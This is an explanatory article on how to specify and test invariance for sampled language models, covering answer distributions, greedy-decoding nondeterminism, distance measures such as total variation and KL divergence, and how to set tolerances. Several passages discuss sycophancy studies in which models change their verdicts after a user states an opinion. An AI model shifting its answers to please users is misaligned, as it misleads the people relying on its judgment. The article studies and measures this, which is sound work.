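# Invariance between the output distributions of sampled language models

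## Why does comparing two sampled answers not test invariance?

A language model is invariant to a feature of a prompt if changing that feature does not change the model's answer. A suggested diagnosis should not change because a nurse phrased the question differently, nor should a verdict on a claim change because the user has given an opinion on it. If a program always returns the same output for the same input, we can test invariance by running it on both versions of the input and comparing the outputs. But language models usually draw their text at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Invariance therefore has to be defined in terms of the probabilities of the answers, and stating and checking it takes statistics and the logics that computer scientists use to verify randomised programs.

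### From token scores to an answer distribution

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example in which a customer-support agent has four candidate tokens, whose scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The sampler draws one token with those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position.

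A few settings change the probabilities before a token is drawn. Temperature divides the scores before softmax, so a temperature below 1 makes the likeliest token more probable. In the toy case, that token's probability rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at temperature 2. Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales. Top-p sampling does the same with the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

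The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so a prompt gives a distribution over texts. Most tests use only the answer in each text, so they apply an answer map, a fixed rule that assigns each text one answer from a finite list, such as "yes" and "no". The probability of each answer is the sum of the probabilities of the texts that map to it, and these sums form the prompt's answer distribution. This distribution depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, so changing the temperature changes it.

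### Paired prompts and the obvious test

Paired prompts differ only in something that should not affect the answer. The difference can be very small. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, pair "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" with a version that puts dots in the initials. The other standard case is a user's opinion. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show a model a moral vignette and its own earlier verdict, add one line from the user, and ask again. The line either asserts the opposite verdict or endorses the model's own in the same wording, and a control prompt omits the line but is otherwise identical byte for byte. Whoever writes the pair has to judge whether the opinion should affect the answer. A user who only says "I'm fairly sure" gives the model little evidence, but a user who reports a lab result gives it a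 reason to change its answer.

The obvious test is to run the model once on each prompt and check that the answers are the same. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*, which means comparing outputs across related inputs when nobody knows the correct output. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) states the rule plainly: paraphrasing an input should not change the output. It reports about 560,000 tests on three models, covering 36 such rules, with an average failure rate of 18%. Studies of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, often use the same design. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) pairs the answer to the question alone with the answer after a user's opinion, and counts the ways in which the two differ.

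Suppose a model answers "yes" to a prompt with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. If the model runs twice on that prompt, one answer is "yes" and the other "no" with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the prompt fails the test against itself 42% of the time. With more possible answers, the chance of disagreement is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 53% for Hydari and Iqbal's four tokens. If the test compares whole texts instead of answers, two long samples will almost never match.

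Averaging over many prompts does not fix this, because the average disagreement rate does not measure the difference between the output distributions. If one prompt gives "yes" half the time, a single answer to it disagrees with a single answer to any other prompt half the time, whether the other prompt's "yes" probability is 0.5 or 0.99. For the Fisher pair, Acharyya and colleagues use 168,700 samples per prompt from a small Llama model to estimate the probability of "yes" at 0.870 without the dots and 0.948 with them. (They give the second question in one place as "Was he a great man?", so the dots may not be the only change.) Those figures imply that two answers to the undotted prompt disagree more often (about 23% of the time) than single answers to the two different prompts do (about 17%).

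Sycophancy tests that show the model its first answer have a similar problem. Huang and Zhang describe a "memoryless redraw", a second answer that ignores the first. If the model above first answered "no", its minority answer, a memoryless redraw would reverse it 70% of the time without any pressure, and a tester counting reversals would record a capitulation. On the moral vignettes, real models stick to an answer they can see far more often than a memoryless redraw would, so Huang and Zhang subtract the reversal rate measured in the control instead of assuming one.

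A single failure can mislead because the same test may pass when rerun. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) took 99,099 tests that had failed once and ran each nine more times. Only 28% failed all ten times, and 38% failed in half of the runs or fewer. The paper concludes that a few runs may be enough to detect violations. That seems optimistic, since it did not rerun the tests that had passed the first time, and some of those presumably passed by luck. Repeated failure also did not distinguish real faults from false alarms, since 21% of real faults and 23% of false alarms failed all ten times.

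Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that each answer is one realisation of a random variable, so a difference between two answers may come entirely from sampling rather than from the change in the prompt. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies the same problem and recommends comparing distributions. Testers have mostly relied on less thorough methods.

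### Turning the sampling off

At temperature 0 each prompt has, in principle, one output, and "the answers must be equal" means something again. (Fixing the sampler's random seed also makes a run repeatable, though it leaves open how two different prompts should share the same random numbers.)

Greedy decoding shows which option is most probable, but not by how much. If the probability of "yes" goes from 0.51 to 0.49 across a pair, the answer at temperature 0 flips and the test records a total change. If it goes from 0.99 to 0.52, the answer stays "yes" and the test records no change, although users of the sampled model now get "no" 48% of the time instead of 1%. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to flip rates, the share of prompts on which the answer changes. A flip rate misses a real change from 0.95 to 0.85 because the probability never crosses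 the decision boundary.

Greedy decoding can also miss the most likely answer, because it picks the most likely token at each step. Suppose the first token is "Yes" with probability 0.40, "No" with 0.35 and "Not" with 0.25, and every text that opens with "Not" goes on to deny the claim. Greedy decoding answers "yes", even though the sampled model answers "no" 60% of the time.

Models on shared servers vary even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, attributes this to changes in batch size. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and its GPU routines pick an order of addition that suits the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are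 using the service. He rejects the more popular explanation, that parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, because the computation that produces a model's scores does not depend on which core finishes first, and repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time.

A difference in the last digits of the scores is usually harmless. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that it can change which token is chosen when the two leading scores are close. The texts can then differ from that token on. Horace He asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight wrote "New York City". With routines that keep the order of addition fixed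 whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. These routines were slower. On a separate benchmark with a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary software.

Changing the attention routine can cause such differences too, even without a change in batching. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only that routine within a single serving program, and the text changed on 39 to 55% of prompts. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the differences in token probabilities and found them negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. So temperature 0 is least repeatable for probabilities around 0.5, where a tiny shift can move all of the output probability from one token to another.

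Fixed-order arithmetic would remove the small numerical variation between runs, but not the abrupt changes in output. Testers also cannot set the temperature on some of the strongest models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says that developers must remove the temperature and top-p settings whenever a model's reasoning is on, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. Documentation from LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models, lists a similar limit for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which returns an error for any temperature other than the default.

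### Voting, and listing what is possible

A tester can leave sampling on, run each prompt several times and compare the most common answers. Voting this way is a respectable technique. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) credits Wang and colleagues' 2023 work on self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and keeps the most frequent final answer. Yang and colleagues use the majority of three runs for some of their flip rates.

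Majority voting has the same jump at one half when used to test invariance. With enough runs, the vote settles on the more probable answer, so it registers a complete change between "yes" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 but no change between 0.99 and 0.52. With few runs, the vote is still random. If a prompt has a "yes" probability of 0.7, two majority votes of three runs each disagree 34% of the time, a modest improvement on the 42% for two single answers. At a probability of 0.51, a vote of 101 runs still comes out "no" about 42% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes roughly 6,800 runs. The vote uses these runs only to decide which side of one half the probability lies on, although they already provide a decent estimate of the probability itself.

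Requiring only that both prompts make the same set of answers possible, whatever their frequencies, does not test invariance, because every model sampled from a softmax without truncation passes. An exponential is never zero, so in exact arithmetic every token has a positive probability at every step, and every finite text is therefore possible after every prompt. A model passes even if it outputs "yes" 99% of the time after the first prompt and 1% of the time after the second.

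Top-k and top-p set some probabilities to zero, so the sets of possible answers can differ under truncation, but very small changes can be enough to make them differ. In the four-token example, the two leading tokens together hold 0.839, so a top-p setting of 0.83 keeps two tokens and a setting of 0.84 keeps three. With the setting fixed at 0.84, a small change in the scores could also change how many tokens are kept, and the test would show a change in which answers are possible. The comparison still doesn't measure how often each answer comes up.

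### A bound on the distance between distributions

Some testers run the unchanged prompt repeatedly and use the disagreement among its answers as a baseline. Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (2026), run a base prompt three times before they judge the effect of rewording it on eight open models. If the probability of "yes" is p for one prompt and q for the other, single answers to the two prompts disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers to the first prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two answers to the second with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the two within-prompt probabilities from the between-prompt probability leaves exactly (p − q)², which depends only on how far apart the two answer distributions are.

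So the requirement may as well mention the distributions from the start. Rauba and colleagues define a system's sensitivity to a change in its input as a non-negative discrepancy between the output distributions before and after the change. Their test then asks whether the two distributions are equal. Exact equality is too much to demand of a specification, though. With 168,700 samples per prompt, the Fisher pair fails a test of equality beyond any doubt, and hardly any rewording would survive one given enough samples. A usable requirement needs a tolerance, the largest distance that the specification accepts. Write A(x) for the answer distribution of prompt x at fixed sampling settings, d for a distance between distributions and ε for the tolerance. The requirement is then:

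d(A(x), A(x′)) ≤ ε for every pair of prompts x and x′ in the specification.

With only two possible answers, we can use the gap between the two "yes" probabilities as d. The table shows this gap alongside the tests that compare answers.

| "Yes" for x | "Yes" for x′ | Two sampled answers disagree | Likeliest answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 42% | same | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 50% | changes | 0.02 |
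| 0.870 | 0.948 | 17% | same | 0.078 |
| 0.99 | 0.52 | 48% | same | 0.47 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the first three pairs pass and the fourth fails. With a tolerance of 0.05, the Fisher pair also fails. The right tolerance depends on how the answers will be used. If a prompt has more than two possible answers, there are several reasonable candidates for d, and they can rank the same pairs differently.

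## How is the distance between two answer distributions measured?

When a prompt has only two possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", the difference between the two probabilities of "yes" can serve as the distance. With three or more answers, there are several differences to combine. For example, suppose a hospital's triage assistant gives replies that all map to one of three answers: see a doctor today, book an ordinary appointment, or stay at home. Its answer distribution is P = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) for one wording of a patient's question and Q = (0.50, 0.35, 0.15) for another. "Today" changes most in percentage points, falling from 60% to 50%, while "home" changes most in proportion, rising by half from 10% to 15%. The standard distances differ mostly in how much weight they give to each kind of change.

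### Total variation distance

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences over all answers a:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

For the triage question this is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.10. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, a review of ten such distances, also define TV as the largest gap between P(E) and Q(E) for any event E, where an event is any set of answers. The two definitions agree because the widest gap comes from collecting every answer that is likelier under P, which here means only "today". Whatever probability those answers lose, the others gain, so the sum of absolute differences counts the same shift twice. TV runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. (Some authors leave out the half, so it is worth checking the definition before borrowing a tolerance from another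 paper.)

A bound on TV limits how much the average of any bounded score can change. Suppose someone scores each answer between 0 and 1, for instance by how much harm it does. If TV is at most ε, the average score changes by at most ε, however the answers are scored. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average scores of the triage pair could differ by at most 10 points. A developer can therefore set the tolerance in a specification before anyone has decided how to score the answers.

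TV also determines how well anyone can guess which prompt produced an answer. Toss a fair coin to choose between the two wordings, run the model once and show someone the answer. With the best possible strategy, that person names the right wording with probability

(1 + TV)/2

which is the complement of the error rate, (1 − TV)/2, in Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*. For the triage pair, the best strategy is to guess the first wording after "today" and the second after anything else. It succeeds with probability ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.55, only slightly better than the coin. The formula covers a single answer, and someone who sees many answers to the same prompt can do much better.

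Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) use TV in *What Did I Do Wrong?* to study language models that classify text. They average a model's class probabilities over 30 rewordings of the instructions and compute the TV between the averages for two inputs of the same class. Their "consistency" measure is one minus that TV. They pair it with a "sensitivity" score, which is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the averaged distribution. This score is reasonable in their experiments because the temperature is 0, so nearly all of the spread comes from the rewordings. It would be misleading for a sampled model, because a model that answers "yes" half the time under every wording would get the highest possible sensitivity even though the TV between any two wordings is 0.

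### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken under the first distribution:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a))

For the triage pair, the KL divergence is 0.60 ln(0.60/0.50) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.35) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.15), or about 0.023 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives 0.024. The difference between the two directions can be much larger, so a specification that uses KL has to state which prompt comes first or bound both directions.

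A bound on KL implies a bound on TV through Pinsker's inequality:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

In the example, the bound is √(0.0226/2) ≈ 0.106, just above the true TV of 0.10. To guarantee a TV of at most 0.10 with this inequality, a tester needs a KL of at most 0.02. The triage pair fails that test even though its TV is exactly 0.10. When KL exceeds 2 nats, the bound is above 1 and gives no information, because TV is never more than 1.

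KL is most useful for long texts because it adds up over tokens. According to Price and colleagues, the KL between two distributions over texts is exactly the sum, over positions, of the KL between the next-token distributions, averaged over texts drawn from the first model or prompt. Anyone who can read the token probabilities can therefore get an unbiased estimate by adding up the next-token KLs along texts sampled this way.

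Unlike KL divergence, total variation (TV) distance does not add up exactly across tokens. Summing the average TVs of the tokens gives an upper bound on the TV of the texts, but often a useless one. For example, a text might have 500 tokens, each an independent choice between two options. If rewording the prompt changes the probability of the first option from 0.50 to 0.51 every time, each token contributes a TV of 0.01. These add up to 5, although TV cannot exceed 1. Each token also contributes a KL of about 0.0002 nats, for a total of 0.1, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the TV of the texts to 0.22. The true value is about 0.18. Computing KL may therefore be useful even when only TV matters.

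KL is infinite whenever P gives positive probability to an output that has zero probability under Q. An untruncated softmax gives every token a positive probability, but top-k sampling gives zero probability to all but the k most likely tokens. Suppose two tokens, each with a probability of about 0.01, rank kth and (k+1)th, and rewording the prompt swaps their order. The sampler then keeps a different one of the two for each prompt, so KL is infinite even though TV is only about 0.01.

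Price and colleagues compared two programs that serve the same small Qwen model, both with top-k set to 20. The total variation distance between their distributions over 500-token texts was 0.586, and about half of that came from texts containing a token that one of the programs had excluded from sampling. Those texts would make an estimate of the KL divergence infinite, however similar the other probabilities were.

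A common fix is to give every missing token a tiny probability, but the KL then depends on the probability chosen. In the example of the two competing tokens, a floor of one in a million gives a KL of 0.09 nats, and a floor of one in a trillion gives 0.23.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two and then averaging the two KL values. It is symmetric and always finite, and with base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 to 1. Even a score close to 0 can reflect a noticeable change. The triage pair scores only 0.008, although the probability of "today" has changed by 10 percentage points. For small changes, both KL and Jensen–Shannon shrink with the square of the gap, so a gap half as large gives about a quarter of the score. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in short biographies and asked a Qwen model for each person's profession.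 The swap increased the Jensen–Shannon divergence by 0.005 more than a paraphrase did. The difference was highly statistically significant, but they thought its size was hard to interpret.

The Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between the square roots of the two distributions' probabilities. For the triage pair it is 0.107, on a scale from 0 to √2. Statisticians like it because it is a true distance and is easy to work with when a distribution has many independent parts.

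### Ratio bounds, with and without slack

A ratio bound limits how many times more likely any event can be under one distribution than under the other. For a factor r of at least 1, it requires that P(E) ≤ r·Q(E) and Q(E) ≤ r·P(E) for every event E. Checking single answers is enough, because an event's probability is the sum of its answers' probabilities. In the triage pair, the ratios are 1.2 for "today", 1.17 for "appointment" and 1.5 for "home", so the smallest factor that works is 1.5.

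The bound comes from privacy research. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced differential privacy in a 2006 paper, later published in a journal as *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017). They consider programs that answer questions about a database of people, and require that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor r. (They write r as e^ε, but this ε is unrelated to the tolerance above.) They rejected TV as too weak to protect privacy, since a program that publishes each record with probability 0.01 keeps the TV at 0.01 while exposing about one person in a hundred.

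A ratio bound controls the average of any nonnegative score, even one with no upper limit. Suppose a wrongly chosen "home" counts as 1,000 units of harm and the other answers count as none. The average harm under P is then 100 units. A TV tolerance of 0.10 would allow it to rise to 200 after a rewording, while a ratio limit of 1.5 would cap it at 150. A ratio bound also implies that TV is at most 1 − 1/r. For r = 1.5 that is 0.33, much looser than the true TV of 0.10.

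Work on sycophancy often reports proportional changes too, but for one chosen probability. *BASIL* (2025) scores a model by the relative change in a probability estimate when a belief belongs to the user instead of a third party. Relative change depends on which answer the tester tracks. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.85, that is a 6% decrease for "yes" but a 50% increase for "no". A ratio bound covers both answers, so the tester doesn't have to choose one. *BASIL* also reports the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability to that of its opposite. This change has the same size for "yes" and "no" (0.46 in the example).

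Like KL, the ratio is infinite when one prompt rules out an answer that the other allows. Privacy researchers deal with this by adding a small slack δ. In the definition that *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) gives, again writing r for e^ε, the requirement becomes

P(E) ≤ r·Q(E) + δ for every event E,

and the same with P and Q exchanged. At r = 1.2, for example, "home" has a probability of 0.15 under Q where 1.2 × 0.10 = 0.12 would be allowed. No other answer exceeds its limit, so a slack of 0.03 is enough. The same two distributions satisfy many such pairs of numbers:

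| Factor r | Smallest slack δ for the triage pair |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 0 |

With r = 1 the slack is TV, with δ = 0 the bound is the pure ratio bound, and the two-parameter version also covers everything in between. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) points out that there is no absolute rule for how small δ must be, so whoever reports the guarantee can pick a δ that makes the other number look better. Its main example is the guarantee for the 2020 US Census, a privacy ε of 19.61 with a δ of one in ten billion. Taken literally, that ε allows a factor of about 330 million. A single pair with δ above 0 also doesn't rule out a catastrophic failure that happens with probability δ. Publishing the whole curve of factors and slacks would fix the cherry-picking, but readers find a curve harder to interpret than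 a number. For a specification, the simplest defence is to fix both numbers before anyone tests the model.

### Chains of rewordings

Users reword a question more than once, and each new wording may be close to the last but far from the first. Let P, Q and R be the answer distributions of three successive wordings. For every answer, the gap between P and R is at most the gap between P and Q plus the gap between Q and R. Adding these up over the answers and halving gives the triangle inequality:

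TV(P, R) ≤ TV(P, Q) + TV(Q, R)

TV tolerances add across successive rewordings. With a tolerance of 0.02 per rewording, the answer distribution can move by up to 0.10 after five rewordings, and after fifty the bound reaches 1, which allows any change. These bounds assume the worst case, in which every rewording moves probability the same way. The effects of ordinary rewordings presumably cancel out to some extent, but a user who keeps rephrasing until the model agrees is selecting for rewordings whose effects add up. Guaranteeing a limit of 0.10 over five rewordings requires a tolerance of at most 0.02 for each.

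Ratio limits multiply over successive rewordings, so five rewordings with a limit of 1.5 each can make an answer up to 7.6 times as likely. Dwork and colleagues use the logarithm of the ratio as their distance partly because logarithms turn the product into a sum.

The KL divergence from the first distribution to the last can be larger than the sum of the KL divergences for the steps between them. Suppose the probability of "yes" goes from 0.50 to 0.25 and then to 0.05. The KL is 0.14 nats for the first step and 0.23 for the second, but 0.83 from start to end, more than twice the sum. A tester who has only the KL values for the steps can use Pinsker's inequality to get an upper bound on the total variation distance (TV) for each step, then add the bounds. In this example they add up to 0.60, and the true TV from start to end is 0.45.

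### TV or KL?

The choice of distance measure can change which pair of prompts looks worse. The table compares the triage pair with Acharyya and colleagues' two prompts about R. A. Fisher and with the top-k example, in which either of two tokens could take the last place.

| Pair | TV | KL (nats) | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage question | 0.10 | 0.023 | 1.5 |
| Fisher, without and with dots | 0.078 | 0.044 | 2.5 |
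| Last place under top-k | 0.01 | infinite | infinite |

The triage pair is the furthest apart by total variation (TV) but the closest by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and by ratio, because the dots in Fisher's initials cut the probability of "no" by more than half, from 0.130 to 0.052.

Price and colleagues argue for total variation distance (TV) because it always lies between 0 and 1, even when truncation gives some answers zero probability. A tester can also estimate TV from a finite number of samples. This is impossible in general for Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, because a finite sample cannot show whether a missing answer is impossible or only rare. A TV of 0.01 means that answers from the two distributions can be drawn jointly so that they match 99% of the time.

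The case for KL is strong. It is easy to compute from token probabilities because it is a sum over tokens. It is also smooth, so developers can train against it directly, and standard language-model training already minimises a quantity that differs from KL only by a constant. KL also keeps growing after TV gets close to its maximum of 1, whereas TV is nearly useless for distinguishing a large change from a huge one in long texts. In the text of 500 two-way choices, changing each probability from 0.50 to 0.60 gives a TV of about 0.98 and a KL of 10 nats. Changing it to 0.70 instead raises TV only slightly, to almost exactly 1, but raises KL to 44 nats.

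In simulations, Yang and colleagues found that KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence detected small effects far better than flip rates did. TV also uses the probabilities, so this result isn't a reason to prefer KL to TV.

Total variation distance seems the better default for a requirement on a short list of answers, mainly because people who know no information theory can argue about whether a value of 0.05 is acceptable. If one of the answers is rare and dangerous, the specification also needs a limit on probability ratios. KL divergence is better for comparing whole texts when token probabilities are available and the sampler does not truncate the distribution.

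### Where the tolerance comes from

The tolerance, meaning the largest distance that still counts as invariance, has to be chosen as a matter of policy, because this mathematics doesn't determine it. The same is true in differential privacy, where Dwork and colleagues call the corresponding number "a parameter chosen by policy".

One way to justify a tolerance is to start from how much harm is acceptable. If 10,000 patients a day ask the triage question, a TV tolerance of 0.01 means that a change of wording can send at most 100 more of them home on an average day. A hospital that could accept only 20 more would need a tolerance of 0.002. If the assistant now sends 10 patients home each day, a tolerance of 0.002 would still allow that number to triple, so the hospital might add a ratio limit. The guessing formula can also help explain a tolerance to outsiders. At a tolerance of 0.10, someone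 who sees one answer can correctly guess which wording produced it at most 55% of the time.

The tolerance can differ from pair to pair. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) study randomized programs that assign people outcomes such as credit offers. They require that the distance between two people's outcome distributions be no larger than the distance between the people themselves, as measured for the task at hand. They expect that a regulator might impose the distances between people or a civil rights group might propose them, and they want these distances to be public and open to revision. They concede that justifying the distances is one of the hardest parts of the scheme. Applied to language models, the same rule would allow almost no difference between the answer distributions for two prompts that differ only in the dots in someone's initials, and more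 if the prompts differ in a user's remark that carries some evidence.

Setting every tolerance to zero does not ensure that a program is useful. In their fairness paper, Dwork and colleagues note that a program that gives everyone the same distribution always meets the bound. A triage assistant that sends every patient home would therefore pass. For this reason, they look for the most useful program among those that meet the bound.

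Another way to set a tolerance is to measure how far the model moves under changes that everyone agrees are trivial. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of answers, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of bias. They propose testing whether the targeted edit causes a larger distance, on average, than a harmless paraphrase of the same prompt.

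The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the targeted edit. Otherwise, a one-word edit would seem to have little effect compared with a heavy rewrite. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, a small Llama model's flip rate on whether a patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14%.

They used matched paraphrases as the baseline to re-examine an earlier study, which had found language models sensitive to gender and writing style in triage questions. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller of two models. The result depends heavily on the baseline. When they instead used the variation among repeated answers to an unchanged prompt, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model were significant, but 12 of those 14 were no longer significant against the paraphrase baseline.

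Whether that is reassuring depends on the question. The paraphrase baseline is the right one for testing whether the model reacts to gender in particular, and Yang and colleagues claim no more than that. They note that an automatic paraphrase can shift the meaning of a clinical text, which inflates the baseline and hides real effects. But using the baseline as a tolerance in a specification would allow a more erratic model to change its answers more. A model that changes one diagnosis in seven when someone rewrites a sentence would be given a large tolerance for changing diagnoses with the patient's gender.

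The harm-based limit should therefore set the tolerance, and the paraphrase distance should help explain a failure. If a hospital can accept a TV of at most 0.05 and trivial rewordings of a question shift the model's answer distribution by 0.08, the model does not meet the requirement. Raising the tolerance to 0.08 would let the model pass without making it any safer.

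## Should the bound apply to the whole text or to the answer in it?

The hospital's triage assistant writes several paragraphs for each patient, but the tolerances discussed so far apply only to the recommendation that an answer map extracts from that text. A stricter specification would bound the distance between the distributions over whole texts, which would also cover warnings, tone and word choice. In practice almost no model could meet it, because small differences in token probabilities build up over a long text.

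### How small differences build up

Suppose that two prompts give next-token distributions within a TV of 0.002 of each other whenever the text so far is the same. At each step we can then draw the two next tokens jointly so that they match at least 99.8% of the time. If we write one text for each prompt this way, all 500 tokens match with probability at least 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the texts differ at most 63% of the time. An event can only be true of one text and false of the other if the texts differ, so no event's probability changes by more than 0.63. For n tokens with a TV of at most ε each, the general bound is:

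TV of the texts ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε

*SimpleMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking (hiding a signal in generated text), proves this for independent tokens with the same argument. The looser bound nε is again the sum of the per-token TVs. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) shows for language models that this bound does not need independence.

The 0.63 is an upper bound, and the true distance can be far smaller. In the earlier text of 500 two-way choices, moving the first option's probability from 0.500 to 0.502 at every choice gives a TV of only about 0.04. But if one prompt makes the model insert an emoji with probability 0.002 at each position, and the other prompt never does, the TV is 0.63, because that is the probability that at least one emoji appears under the first prompt.

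*Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for independent tokens with equal TVs, the distance between texts of n tokens is roughly between √n and n times the per-token TV, until it gets close to 1. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) proves that no estimate based on the per-token TVs alone can close this gap. For 500 tokens, the upper end is about 22 times the lower, so a tester who wants the distance between texts has to measure it directly.

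That distance never falls as the texts get longer, since any event about the first 500 tokens is also an event about the first 2,000. If the tokens are independent and each differs by the same amount, it approaches 1. It passes 0.5 after about 350 tokens in the emoji example, and after more than 110,000 for the two-way choices. Real tokens depend on each other, so the distance can level off below 1, for instance if only the opening sentence differs. Under the general bound, a developer would need a per-token TV of about 0.0001 to guarantee a text TV of at most 0.05 over 500 tokens.

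### One model on two servers

Price and colleagues measured how far apart the distributions of whole texts are when the model and prompt stay the same. They compared vLLM and SGLang, two inference engines, which are programs that load a model's weights and answer users' requests. Both engines ran identical weights of Qwen3-0.6B on the prompt "Tell me a story about a robot learning to paint." Each wrote 512 stories in a single batch, at temperature 1 and top-k 20. Price and colleagues blocked the end-of-text token so that every story ran to exactly 500 tokens, and they estimated the TV from the probabilities that the two engines gave to the stories.

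At the TV of 0.586 given earlier, the best possible guesser could read one story and name the engine correctly 79% of the time. (The guesser would need both engines' token probabilities. A human reader would presumably do no better than a coin.) The estimate depends heavily on the settings:

| Prompt | Top-k | TV at 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 5 | 0.86 |
| Story | 20 | 0.59 |
| Story | 100 | 0.45 |
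| Code | 20 | 0.37 |

With top-k at 5, most of the distance (0.73 of the 0.86) came from stories containing a token that one engine had excluded. With top-k at 100, such stories contributed only 0.06, while ordinary differences in probability contributed 0.39, up from 0.13. The total distance was still falling at 100, so the experiment doesn't show what it would be without truncation.

The story and the coding task were the extremes among six prompts. The tokens Qwen chose had an average probability of 0.70 in the code and 0.54 in the story. The engines' probabilities differ less for tokens with probabilities near 1, and such tokens are also unlikely to fall below the top-k cutoff. Price and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively because it rests on only two prompts. If it is right, larger models that assign higher probabilities to the tokens they choose should show smaller distances.

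Batch size also affects the distance. Price and colleagues kept the same stories and recomputed their probabilities in batches of 256 and 1,024, which gave 0.363 and 0.423. These are not full TVs, because the stories still came from the original batches of 512. The drop from 0.586 probably overstates the effect of batching, since the recomputed figures use a top-k of 100, and that change alone lowers the distance to 0.45 in the table. The gap between 0.363 and 0.423 does come from batching.

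A second run, with 2,000-token stories, gave a TV of 0.541 after 500 tokens and 0.677 after 2,000. vLLM reproduced the first 500 tokens of its earlier stories exactly, but SGLang's behavior changed. SGLang reserves memory for the full length of every text, so it could no longer fit all 512 stories into one batch, and its batches differed between generating the stories and scoring them. When it scored its own stories, 19% contained a token within the first 500 to which it now assigned zero probability. Part of the measured TV therefore came from SGLang's own inconsistency between generation and scoring.

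This model would thus fail a tolerance of 0.05 or 0.10 on whole texts when answering the same prompt on two servers. The bound would also penalise good replies. If one patient writes "tummy ache" and another "stomach pain", a considerate reply may well repeat the patient's phrase, and the two text distributions would then barely overlap even if the medical advice were the same.

### From texts to answers

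Write P and Q for two prompts' distributions over texts, f for the answer map, and f(P) and f(Q) for the answer distributions that result. Then:

TV(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q)

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing data cannot make two sources easier to tell apart. For any set of answers E, such as "today" and "appointment", the answer is in E exactly when the text is in the set of texts that f maps into E, so both events have the same probability under either prompt. Every gap between the answer distributions is therefore also a gap between the text distributions, and the largest gap between the answers cannot exceed the largest gap between the texts. Ratio bounds also carry over, with or without slack, because they are conditions on every event. KL, Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger also obey the inequality.

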